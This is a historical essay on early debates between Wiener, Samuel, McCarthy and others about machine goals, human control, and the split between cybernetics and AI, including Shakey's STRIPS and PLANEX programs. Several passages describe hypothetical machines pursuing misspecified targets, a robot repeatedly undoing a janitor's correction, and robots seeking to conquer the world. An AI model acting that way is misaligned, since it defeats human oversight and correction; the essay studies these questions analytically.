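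In using the phrase "as specified in advance", Samuel writes as though the specified intention and the real one were the same, but they differ in all of Wiener's examples. In the warehouse case, the programmer specified production, while the owner intended profit and would have said so if anyone had described the warehouse to him. Wiener's argument requires only a badly stated goal and a machine that people cannot stop in time, and Samuel's argument rules out neither.

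Samuel's argument about responsibility was stronger. If the machine's intentions come from people, people have to answer for the results. Talk of machines taking over can hide the roles of the manager who chose the target and the official who approved it. Samuel also had a good case about the machines of his time. Burck noted that an ordinary program contained thousands of instructions and that its programmer had to spell out the rules in minute detail. Samuel said the checkers program won because of its memory, accuracy and speed, and that it used no technique a person could not know. A mistake in its scoring could lose it a game, and anyone could see the result on the board.

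Wiener and Samuel disagreed most deeply about whether people have to understand a machine before they can build it. In 1964 Samuel expected that programs would one day modify their own rules, write programs for other machines and design more powerful machines. But he said they could do none of this until people had shown them how, which would require people to understand still more than they already did. Human control would therefore grow along with the machines' abilities. Wiener thought that a machine that learned could outgrow its builder's understanding. He pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all the new habits of his checkers program, Samuel should have been able to beat it easily.

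Samuel had to understand how his checkers program changed its weights, but he did not have to know which weights it would settle on or what moves they would produce in a given position. This hardly matters in checkers, but the operators of a machine that advises on missiles most need to know what it will do in a crisis, and they could understand its learning procedure perfectly without knowing that. Wiener's argument, which drew on Samuel's own program, was the better one on this point.

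The exchange also bears on whether AI researchers' methods made them overlook goals. The machine at the center of Wiener's warning was an ordinary digital computer that scored board positions and searched through moves, and the warning would be the same for a device built from magnets. His theory of feedback helped him describe how supervision fails, but he took the point about wishes from folk tales. Samuel replied that machines have no will, not that symbols or programs made the problem go away. Wiener's essay on learning machines had gone unpublished in 1949, but by the end of 1960, AI researchers who read Science had seen both the specification question and the control question in plain language. Minsky answered Samuel's letter in his survey but did not discuss Wiener's bottle factory example.

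### Wiener's second version

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures that Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar near Paris that summer. It repeats the argument from *Science* and is clearer about the role of people. Wiener wrote that we usually get what we want through feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what we expected so that we can turn back before it is too late. If the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, a catastrophe becomes much more likely. He wrote that he would hate to take the first ride in a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab if it headed for a tree.

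The book comes closest to Samuel's subject where Wiener warns that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals". He adds that its designer has to make it do so and must foresee every step of the process. This requirement is too strict, and it conflicts with his statement elsewhere in the book that nobody foresees everything a learning machine will do. If both statements are true, nobody can safely design a learning machine and leave it to run unsupervised. Wiener seems to have accepted this, at least for important uses, because he recommended keeping a person in the system.

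Wiener's main example is machine translation, where the criterion of success is hard to reduce to rules. He proposed a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and the result must be recognizably equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that returned every text unchanged, for example, would pass it without translating anything. He therefore wanted an expert translator to criticize the machine's work and teach it as one would a pupil. The machine could also offer several versions of a sentence and leave the choice to the expert. He thought expert involvement was even more important in medical diagnosis, where a machine that completed the diagnosis without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

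Engineers dealt with such dangers differently, by making devices that fail harmlessly. A pump that breaks down, for example, should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener agreed that this was useful against a danger somebody had already understood, but it does little against one that nobody has recognized. A safeguard that responds to failure also will not stop a machine that is correctly pursuing a bad target, because that machine has not broken down.

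Specifying a machine's purpose more carefully helps only up to a point. Wiener noted that a machine trained to win a war game would ignore the survival of its own side unless the definition of victory included it. A programmer could add that condition but might still leave out another harm. If the man with the monkey's paw had asked for £200 without harm to his son, his wife might have died in the accident instead. Purposes also go out of date. Growing more food is a safe aim where hunger is the great threat, but Wiener thought that without that threat, overproduction and waste become problems. He wrote that society has to reconsider even the basis of its own stability from time to time.

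Wiener, who worried most about machines' goals, thought people had been able to ignore the problem because machines were weak. A poor understanding of our own purposes had done little harm in the past, he thought, because we lacked the technical means to act on them very effectively. In his words, "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". This also explains why he and Samuel reacted so differently to the same checkers program, since Samuel was judging the program as it was and Wiener was considering what later machines might do.

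Wiener and Samuel had come to hold similar views on responsibility. The book criticizes the "gadget worshiper", a manager or official who likes machines because they never talk back, and who may also want something else to blame for a terrible decision. Wiener compared this to putting some blank cartridges among the live ones for a firing squad. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. He said that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He also said machines would not declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will".

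Samuel could have agreed with almost all of that, but Wiener kept the part of his argument that Samuel had not answered. The month before he died, he told the magazine that anyone who gives a computer a formal criterion for winning a war had better be sure that it is what they really want and "not a formalization of what you want". He said the country needed machines that would show what happens if someone pushes the button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it. Such a machine would supply information and leave the action to people, who would at least have a chance to notice its errors.

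### How others took the dispute

The subject already had a sizable literature. RAND published Paul Armer's paper "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" on September 30, 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply, and a reading list reproduced in Ptak (2011) describes the paper's bibliography as extensive. Armer returned to the topic in the magazine Datamation in March 1963.

Public anxiety was mostly about jobs, dignity and survival. Hong treats Wiener's article as the symbol of a new way of thinking about people and machines in the 1960s, and ties it to fears of automation and of accidental nuclear war. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul feared that technology as a whole was escaping human control and turning people into parts of a machine. In a comic poem of 1961, "A Sigh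 for Cybernetics", thinking machines outwit their masters and make "mincemeat of Wieners". Few of the worries that Hong describes are about a machine that carries out a request someone should not have made.

Fortune's October 1964 report sorted the public's fears into three kinds: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to humiliate people, and that people would leave important decisions to them. Samuel was the article's main voice of moderation. He held that people would stay in control, but he allowed one exception, that someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain and it could act independently. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

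To support Samuel and reassure its readers, the article cited an estimate that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. But the article counted 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to about $10.5 billion, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about a hundred million. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the cost would be around $1 trillion. The real obstacle, as Samuel said, was that nobody knew how the brain's cells were connected.

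Two psychologists and an academic who did not share Samuel's confidence raised the specification question in Fortune. Ulric Neisser, who had criticized problem-solving programs for their single motive, explained why it mattered outside the laboratory. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But machines were "shallowly motivated", which made them safe for technical problems with simple criteria of success and unsafe for social, military or moral decisions, in which people weigh many things at once. People expect a human official to do the right thing in circumstances nobody foresaw, whereas a computer could deal only with the situation its programmer had anticipated.

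David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, had made a case in Science very close to Wiener's, with a more ordinary example. They wrote that someone who plans a highway by calculating physical factors may get a route that disfigures everything around it, because the calculation has no term for ugliness. They also warned that military systems might react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. "Until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines", they wrote, people should not let mechanized systems act on human systems without human review.

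Burck thought their case was one-sided and rested on supposition, although he added that only a fool would ignore it. He gave two reasons for confidence. He argued that programming forces people to formulate their problems more thoroughly than ever before, so they can hardly overlook the gaps, and that a company that leaves its judgment to a machine will lose business to smarter competitors. The first reason has some force, but a highway planner who has carefully formulated the wrong problem may be all the more confident in the answer. The second applies well to a bottle factory, because the rest of the industry can learn from its bankruptcy. It doesn't apply to missiles, because the mistake would leave no competitors to benefit from it.

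Robert Fano, who directed Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer is like a knife, which is useful at the table and dangerous in irresponsible hands. Many engineers probably agreed. The comparison fits Wiener's earlier warnings about owners and generals, but not the bottle factory, because a knife does nothing after its owner puts it down.

### Samuel's comments of 1981

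In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel, by then at Stanford, to comment on Wiener's calm 1952 paper about automatic machinery. Samuel told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. In his drafts, Samuel contrasted the early paper with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed greatly to human progress.

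Two decades without a disaster are some evidence for this. No learning machine had started a war, and businesses had gained a lot from computers. But Wiener had warned about what would follow if people gave fast, irrevocable control to a machine with a badly chosen goal. People mostly did not do that in those two decades, so the lack of a disaster cannot show that he was wrong. Samuel himself thought the machines had advanced. In one draft he predicted that the new integrated circuits would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, because he expected them to take computers into many areas that Wiener had thought closed to them.

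In another draft, Samuel accused those who agreed with Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings". This was unfair to Wiener, who in 1964 had blamed lazy and irresponsible people. Samuel also repeated with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that the machine's dangers come from our own shortcomings. He wrote that computers had become far more complex since then, "but the conclusion is still valid". He meant this to reassure, but human shortcomings would also be to blame if a factory buried its owner in bottles.

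## How the two research communities separated, 1956–1975

### Shared conferences

Artificial intelligence got its name at Dartmouth, but for several years AI researchers still went to the same conferences as the cyberneticists. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* lists Minsky, McCarthy, Newell, Simon and Shaw among those at the first conference on self-organizing systems, in 1959. It also lists McCulloch, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask, and Frank Rosenblatt, whose Perceptron network learned to recognize patterns.

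The conference was about how order can arise in a system that nobody has arranged in detail. This seems to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which order breaks down over time. Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, answered that an organism can become more orderly by taking energy and order from its surroundings, even as total disorder increases.

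Newell recalled that through the early 1960s everyone who studied the mind as a mechanism knew everyone else's work, in what he called "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". He dated the end of this period to about 1965, but couldn't name an event that marked it, and described the dates in his history as highly approximate. He had helped to found one of the two communities, so his account of the split needs checking against the cyberneticists' own.

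The guest lists give some support to his dates. In June 1961 von Foerster's laboratory held a symposium on self-organization at Allerton Park in Illinois. Hutchinson, in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, lists McCulloch, Ashby, Pask, the economist Friedrich Hayek and several others, but none of AI's founders. He names only the most notable guests, but he would surely have included Minsky or Simon if they had attended.

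### Four choices that lined up

Newell attributed the separation to four choices researchers had to make. He thought the choices were distinct, and that in the early years people made them in almost every combination.

**Symbolic or continuous systems.** Researchers had to decide what kind of description counts as a theory of intelligence. A description of Ashby's Homeostat at a given moment gives the angles of four magnets and the currents between them, all of which vary continuously. A description of the General Problem Solver lists the expressions in its memory and the goals it has not yet achieved. The terms that describe one system don't apply to the other, and Newell thought that theories of these two kinds could hardly be compared.

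**Problem solving or recognition.** The Logic Theorist searched for proofs. The Numarete, which Paul Weston built at von Foerster's laboratory for $1,200 in 1961, recognized how many objects were on a square of 144 light-sensitive cells. Each of its circuits examined three neighboring cells in a row. The circuit's output was 2 if an object covered the middle cell, minus 1 for each covered neighbor, so it was zero in the middle of an object and positive at its edge. If two objects cover cells 3 to 5 and cells 8 to 10 of a row, the covered cells at 3, 5, 8 and 10 each give 1, which makes four edges and therefore two objects. Another layer of circuits combined the rows, and the answer appeared in a fifth of a second. The Numarete had no step that corresponds to counting, whereas a typical program would have found the objects one at a time and kept a tally.

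**Psychology or neurophysiology.** EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning, was meant to behave like a person memorizing syllables, with no claim that its parts matched nerve cells. Murray Babcock's Dynamic Signal Analyzer imitated the inner ear. He and his colleagues at Illinois believed that the ear's rows of fine hairs analyze a sound at many frequencies at once, so they built a bank of electronic filters to do the same. According to Asaro, physiologists may since have changed their minds about how the ear does this, but the machine sharpened sounds well.

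**Performance or learning.** James Slagle's 1963 program solved college calculus problems, and it would get better at them only if a programmer improved it. Babcock's Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton had no particular task. It was a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger with use, so its behavior depended on everything that had happened to it.

A researcher's answer to one of these questions does not logically determine their answers to the others. EPAM was a symbolic program about learning. Samuel's checkers program solved problems by searching through moves but learned by adjusting numerical weights. According to Newell, cybernetics had a settled position on only two of the questions, favoring continuous systems and looking to neurophysiology.

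The four choices became linked because each method made some tasks easier. Networks of continuous signals were suited to comparing patterns, and programs to searching for proofs. Programs also worked on tasks that psychologists could study in people, while networks resembled the nervous system. By 1965, Newell wrote, the four choices had become one. People who thought in continuous variables worked in electrical engineering departments, and AI researchers worked in the new computer science departments. At the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London in 1971, it was decided that later conferences would refuse papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought this only confirmed a separation that had already happened.

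AI researchers were also at odds with their new colleagues in computer science, most of whom saw computers as machines for handling numbers. Computer scientists measured the size of a computation by how many multiplications it took, and AI researchers were proud that their programs contained none. Engineers found it odd to give a computer half-analyzed rules of thumb when a programmer could have studied the problem and found the best solution. AI researchers spent much of their effort in these early years defending the idea that a computer could be intelligent at all.

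### Military money on both sides

The concept of AI came from the private sector, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the field's growth depended largely on public money. Most of the federal support came from the Defense Department, mainly its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) treats two events as decisive: ARPA was chosen in 1961 as the main agency for funding computer science, and it opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. The office soon funded Project MAC at MIT and a similar project at Stanford. Skinner thinks the free rein ARPA gave researchers mattered most for AI.

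The money helped create lasting institutions. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, notes that the founders of the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also helped build computer science programs that are still the top three in the United States. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were among the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing.

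Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory, which opened at the University of Illinois on January 1, 1958, was the main center of American cybernetics. It belonged to the department of electrical engineering, but the university paid only a fraction of its costs, and research grants had to cover even a secretary's wages. Ashby held a permanent professorship there from 1961, as did the philosopher Gotthard Günther from 1967.

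Müller's *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) lists all 25 of the laboratory's sponsored projects. The Air Force paid for 15 of them, and the Army and the Navy for one each. The other eight had civilian sponsors, such as the National Science Foundation and the Public Health Service. Wiener had refused military money on principle since the 1940s, but the laboratory that continued work in his field depended on it. Military sponsorship therefore does not distinguish cybernetics from AI in this period.

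The terms of the money may have mattered more than its source. Most of the laboratory's grants lasted three years or less, and von Foerster had to keep renewing them. Weston and his colleagues planned Numaretes with 4,900 and even 160,000 cells, but gave them up when the Navy withdrew its support. (Asaro puts this at the end of 1963, while Müller's list has the Navy contract ending in July 1961.)

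### The end of the Biological Computer Laboratory

In the spring of 1968 the laboratory had seven grants. Three years later it had one, and from October 1972 to August 1973 it had none.

The Biological Computer Laboratory's patrons at the Air Force were Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, two civilians in the Directorate of Information Sciences. Around the beginning of 1970 they lost their positions and the directorate was dissolved. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher in Georgia with a contract from the same office, had been promised more money and at least one more colleague. In January he learned by telegram that there had been no money since December. In a letter that July, which appears in Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, von Foerster wrote that he was in Washington nearly every other week looking for ways to get funding, which officials kept closing off.

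Congress had also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which took effect in 1969–70 and restricted military research money to projects with a direct connection to military operations. Its supporters wanted to calm campuses where students were protesting against the Vietnam War. Umpleby writes in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch* that von Foerster said his laboratory's research on cognition had no application to a military mission, which made it ineligible for this money.

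Von Foerster kept writing proposals, several of them for systems that ordinary citizens could question in plain language. These are the main ones, with the grants that followed according to Müller's list of sponsors:

| Proposal | Agency | Sum requested | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | U.S. Office of Education | $139,000 for one year | none |
| August 1970 | Air Force | $69,875 for the first of two years | ran to September 1972 |
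| February 1972 | National Science Foundation | $917,841 for four years | none |
| June 1972 | Air Force | $99,906 | none |
| June 1973 | POINT, a San Francisco foundation | $16,000 | ran to August 1974 |

The largest proposal was for "a citizen–society problem solving interface". People would use terminals in everyday places to ask about public problems, and each question would become part of the database. The proposal's anonymous reviewers raised different objections. A specialist in perception thought the machines could not cope with human cognition, a computer expert wanted another programming language, and one who seems to have been a social scientist doubted that research on cognition would be useful to society. Another, who knew Terry Winograd's and Seymour Papert's projects at MIT well, called the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

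By August 1972 the laboratory had one employee, and von Foerster was paying its expenses himself. He also had trouble with the university. Students in one of his courses had produced a guide to campus life that critics thought obscene, and he had to defend it at a hearing. When he told his department head in 1974 that he planned to retire, he thought he heard a sigh of relief. The laboratory closed soon afterward, though winding up its work took until about 1976.

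Müller blames the decline on a lack of funding alone, but the Mansfield Amendment applied to AI laboratories too. Skinner treats the amendment as part of a funding crisis that those laboratories survived. She credits their survival to George Heilmeier of ARPA, who worked with AI's leaders to keep the field capable of both research and applications. AI researchers had powerful departments and an official who would argue for them in the Pentagon, while von Foerster had lost Wooster and Swanson.

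### Where the study of control went

The mathematics of feedback stayed in engineering. Control engineers kept designing autopilots and regulators for chemical plants, and developed methods for finding the best control under a given measure of performance. They normally worked for someone who had already chosen the target.

Cybernetics as a general science moved in another direction. In 1974 von Foerster introduced "second-order cybernetics", which applies the theory of control to the people who observe a system as well as to the system. A first-order cyberneticist might study how a thermostat regulates a room. A second-order cyberneticist would also ask who chose to treat the room and thermostat as a system, and why. This leads to questions about the purposes of observers rather than machines. Von Foerster's later readers included family therapists, management consultants and the German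 sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Umpleby writes that theoretical work moved largely to Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, and he disputes the historian Ronald Kline's judgment that American cybernetics ended in 1975.

Before its decline, the Illinois laboratory produced one of the best-known results in cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that a regulator has to model whatever it regulates. Designers had treated a model as one option among many. The theorem concerns any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple", and a greenhouse shows what this means. Suppose that the weather and the heater together determine the temperature inside, in degrees:

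| Weather | Heater off | Low | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Mild | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Warm | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A controller that always keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees has to be set to "high" in cold weather, "low" in mild weather and "off" in warm weather, so anyone who knows its setting can work out the weather. The controller is a model of what it regulates in the sense that their states match.

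The simplicity condition rules out needless variation in the controller's actions. If the heater had two identical burners, a controller could choose at random which one to light. It would keep the temperature just as steady, but the theorem would not cover it because its actions would no longer depend only on the weather.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it describes only the best and simplest regulators. A greenhouse controller that is merely good enough for tomatoes need not meet its conditions. The proof also establishes less than the word "model" implies. According to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online critique, Conant and Ashby showed only that such a regulator acts *as if* it first worked out the state of the system and then based its action on that state. It need not do this internally, so the greenhouse controller could be a weather gauge wired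 to a switch. The critique also describes shortcomings in the proof of this weaker claim, and offers a modified theorem with conditions under which a regulator must build a model inside itself.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and recover something like the original idea by locating the model in an observer's interpretation of the agent. The corollary in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* says that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. Brains may well do this, but because of its limits, the theorem does not show that they have to.

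Conant and Ashby's theorem also leaves the aim of regulation unexamined. They measured success by how little the outcome varies. In the greenhouse, a controller that chooses "full", "high" and "low" as the weather gets warmer keeps the temperature at exactly 30 degrees. By this measure it is as good a regulator as the first one, even if it kills the seedlings. In 1970, two researchers who had kept to cybernetics left out the specification question as completely as Newell, Shaw and Simon had with the General Problem Solver. A single technical paper cannot represent a whole field, but it is evidence against the idea that AI researchers stopped considering bad targets because they used symbols.

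### Explanations for the split

Personal rivalry played some part. McCarthy wanted to avoid Wiener, and Müller reports that the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, later a guest at the Illinois laboratory, got on badly with Minsky's group at MIT around 1959. But AI's founders were willing to share a conference with McCulloch that year, and Wiener's death in 1964 did not bring the two communities back together.

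Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, stress the two groups' different mathematical training. Control theorists knew calculus and matrix algebra, which suit systems with a fixed set of continuous variables. AI researchers used logic and computation because these let them work on language and planning. This account fits Newell's first choice well and explains why the groups came to study different problems. It explains individuals less well, since McCulloch and Pitts had applied logic to nerve cells, and Minsky knew a lot about neural networks before he gave them up.

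The success of working programs probably best explains how the split began. Umpleby, a cyberneticist, gives a similar account. He says that an intelligent machine could be made either by writing a procedure for it or by letting a large network organize itself through learning. Nobody at the time knew how to do the second, so people drawn to AI chose the first. Newell also thought that programs forced researchers to take sides on the four choices. Asaro adds that digital simulation had overtaken the Illinois laboratory's style of analog machine by the late 1960s.

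Funding explains the later stages of the split better than its beginning. The Mansfield Amendment came about five years after the date Newell gives for the end of the split, so it can explain why the laboratory closed but not why its members and the AI researchers had already stopped meeting. ARPA's money arrived midway through the split and probably made it permanent by paying for laboratories, students and professorships on one side.

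People inside cybernetics, as well as outside it, charged that the field was vague. At a Macy conference, Bigelow told Ashby that his homeostasis might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Babcock's automaton is open to the same complaint, since nobody could have said whether it had succeeded at anything. Müller, however, attributes the rejection of von Foerster's last proposals to specialists each judging an interdisciplinary project by the standards of their own field. Umpleby blames American scientists' lack of schooling in philosophy and the retirement of European professors who had it, but those professors began to retire in the 1980s, much too late to explain a split in the 1960s.

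None of these five explanations is about whether machines have the right goals. Newell wrote that the decline of American cybernetics "had nothing whatsoever to do with any change of opinion" about purpose in machines. He was a partisan, but Müller and Umpleby, who clearly sympathize with cybernetics, do not contradict him and instead blame money, politics and education. If AI researchers had driven out cybernetics because cyberneticians asked awkward questions about goals, its defenders would have had good reason to mention it.

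The split may still have affected those questions indirectly. Most AI researchers chose to work on performance rather than learning, so they rarely built the kind of machine whose values Minsky had thought might drift.

Of the three dozen issues in Newell's table of what divided AI, only one has what he called a "fundamentally ethical dimension". From about 1960, researchers disagreed about whether to build systems that replace people or systems that help them. The disagreement separated AI from the study of how people and computers work together, not from cybernetics. Researchers treated the choice as a personal preference and declared it in the prefaces of their papers. Newell admitted that those who leaned toward AI "did not so much meet this issue head on as ignore it".

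## What AI researchers said about machine goals after the split, 1965–1995

### Why the debate about purpose stopped

In his table of the issues that had divided AI, Newell dated "mechanism versus teleology" from 1640 to 1945. The period starts with Descartes, whose separation of mind from matter made mechanisms seem purposeless, and ends with the cyberneticians' claim that feedback can give a machine a purpose. Newell wrote that AI researchers had since added many more examples of purposeful machines but no new kind of argument, and that the issue had "never been unsettled within AI as a field".

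On this account, AI researchers stopped debating whether machines can have purposes because they assumed that machines can. In Newell's view, they had little choice, because a machine can show intelligence only by accomplishing harder and harder tasks, and so anyone who sets out to build an intelligent machine already assumes that it can pursue an end. But having purposes doesn't require much intelligence, as animals plainly show, so skeptics outside the field could still deny machines other abilities. In the 1940s they denied that machines could have purposes, in the 1950s they denied that machines could be intelligent, and in the 1960s some said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn.

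Samuel had told Wiener the opposite in 1960, that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmer's intentions. One pioneer thought machines obviously have purposes and another thought they obviously don't, so both considered the matter closed. Either answer makes it easy to stop thinking about the subject, and neither helps anyone judge whether a particular machine has the right goal.

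Newell's table is also a rough record of what the field argued about. None of its 36 entries is about which goals people should give machines, or how they would correct a machine that had the wrong one. This is only moderate evidence that AI researchers lost sight of these questions, because a table of disputes leaves out anything that everybody agreed on. Newell did come close to the specification question once. While dating the idea that machines have no feelings, he remarked that the golem of Rabbi Loew, a legendary artificial man of 1580, was striking for its literal-mindedness rather than its heartlessness. Wiener had feared the same trait in his stories about wishes, but Newell did not pursue it and, having used the golem to settle a date, went on to Frankenstein's monster.

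### A robot's goal as a formula

By the late 1960s researchers were connecting problem-solving programs to machines that moved. Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. It moved among large blocks in a few rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, combined logic with the means-ends analysis of the General Problem Solver.

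STRIPS represents the world as a list of sentences, such as "the box is in room B". A goal is a formula that has to become true. The program first tries to prove the goal from the list. If it can't, it looks for actions that would supply what the proof lacks. Each action consists of conditions that must hold beforehand, sentences to delete from the list and sentences to add. A simplified set might look like this:

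| Action | Must be true first | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from room A to room B | robot in A | robot in A | robot in B |
| Go to the box | robot and box in the same room | robot's old position | robot beside the box |
| Push the box from B to A | robot beside the box, both in B | robot in B, box in B | robot in A, box in A |

Suppose the robot is in room A, the box is in room B, and the goal is "the box is in A". Only pushing adds that sentence. To push the box, the robot must be beside it, and to go to the box, the robot must be in the same room, which it reaches by going from A to B. The plan is therefore the three actions in the order of the table.

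A plan can fail when real wheels carry it out. In 1972 Fikes, Nilsson and Peter Hart described a second program, PLANEX, that monitored the plan's execution. For each point in the plan, it used a record of what had to be true for the remaining steps to succeed:

| Steps still to do | What must be true |
|---|---|
| all three | robot in A, box in B |
| the last two | robot in B, box in B |
| the last one | robot beside the box, both in B |
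| none | box in A |

Before each action, the program finds the lowest true row and continues from there. If the robot stops short of the box, the second row is still true, so it tries again. If somebody has already carried the box into A, the last row is true and the robot has nothing left to do. If somebody has taken the box to a third room, no row is true, and STRIPS has to make a new plan.

Unlike the General Problem Solver, Shakey's programs compared the plan with the robot's readings and acted on the difference. This is negative feedback, using a list of sentences instead of a number. Symbolic AI had therefore not abandoned feedback permanently, whatever its founders thought of cybernetics.

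Execution monitoring checks whether the last step worked, which is one part of the control question, but it does not help people correct the robot. Suppose the box will block a fire exit in room A, so a janitor drags it back into B while the robot is still working. At the next check, the robot finds the box in B, goes to it and pushes it out again. The program can't distinguish the janitor's correction from a slip of the wheels, and better sensors would only make the robot quicker to undo what he did. At the institute somebody could switch Shakey off, so its builders had little practical reason to pursue the problem.

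They also left the specification question to whoever typed in the goal. If a vase stands in the doorway, the robot may break it and still achieve its goal, because the goal mentions only the box. STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its lists mention, so if the program's description of the world includes the vase at all, it still lists the vase as whole. A programmer could add "the vase is unbroken" to the goal, but would first have to think of the vase.

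### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy wanted to make talk about machines' beliefs and goals precise. The simplest example in his 1979 paper was a thermostat. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermostat turns the heat on at 19, turns it off at 21, and leaves it alone in between. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about the weather.

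John McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he set criteria for ascribing beliefs and goals well. The machine's beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly with what it observes, it should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should be ascribed no more beliefs than its behavior requires. These criteria exclude stones. They also exclude cars, which are more complicated than thermostats, because it is hard to find beliefs or goals that account for what cars do.

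Describing machines as having beliefs was mainly useful for fixing them. McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, the large program that divides one computer among many users. People often kept such a system for years and continually made small changes to it, often without having written it. When the system doesn't run a user's program, a repairer can ask whether it believes that the user has used up his quota or doesn't want to run, and can test these guesses with little knowledge of the code. This contributes to the control question because Wiener had worried that people would not understand a machine in time to correct it, and McCarthy was proposing a quicker way to understand it.

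McCarthy applied the method even to his own heating system when the upstairs of his house was too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Shakey's programs already did some of this, but they did not report their failures as he proposed.

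McCarthy looked for a false belief or a failed action in that story, not a wrong goal, though his account of thermostats could have covered one. If somebody sets the dial to 30 by mistake and the room is at 25, then under McCarthy's three beliefs the thermostat believes the room is too cold. That is correct by its own setting, so nothing appears to be wrong. He also mentioned a second description, in which the thermostat has one belief about the temperature and another about what it should be. The mistake then appears as a belief that the room should be at 30. McCarthy was unsure which description was better, and the use he suggested for the second was dealing with faulty thermometers.

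Outside AI, the argument was still about whether a machine can believe anything. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called the claim that thermostats have beliefs his all-time favorite among exaggerated claims for the computer. Searle had become famous for imagining someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding any of them. He thought a computer running a program was in the same position. His objection concerns whether machines can have beliefs, and even if he was right, a repairer could still use McCarthy's method on a time-sharing system.

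### McCarthy on the motives of robots

Even McCarthy, who had named the field and wanted nothing to do with Wiener, wrote about machine goals in 1972, which is evidence against the claim that concern about them faded. *Robots* (McCarthy, 1972), an unfinished article for general readers, lists six problems that researchers had to solve, two of them about goals. The third is what purposes people might wish a robot to have and how to represent them in a computer, including "restrictions we would like robots to observe". The fifth is how we can be sure that intelligent robots will "behave nicely" and will not get notions of conquering the world "either for themselves or for people that might like to do that".

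These are the specification question, the control question, and Wiener's older worry about the people who own the machines. McCarthy wrote that researchers had solved none of the six problems but had made a start on all of them. It is unclear what start he had in mind for the fifth. The article then turns to chess programs and breaks off partway through that discussion.

He sounded less concerned in his published remarks from the same decade. In a note to the 1979 paper, he wrote that artificial intelligence was "not much concerned with aesthetics and ethics". He also thought that people probably shouldn't make machines whose actions one could judge morally. Such a machine would need beliefs like "this action would harm someone". No existing machine had such beliefs, and he thought even one with unlimited problem-solving ability might not need them. This fits poorly with his own wish for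 restrictions, because a robot would need some idea of harm to obey an order to hurt nobody, though not to obey an order to stay out of the kitchen.

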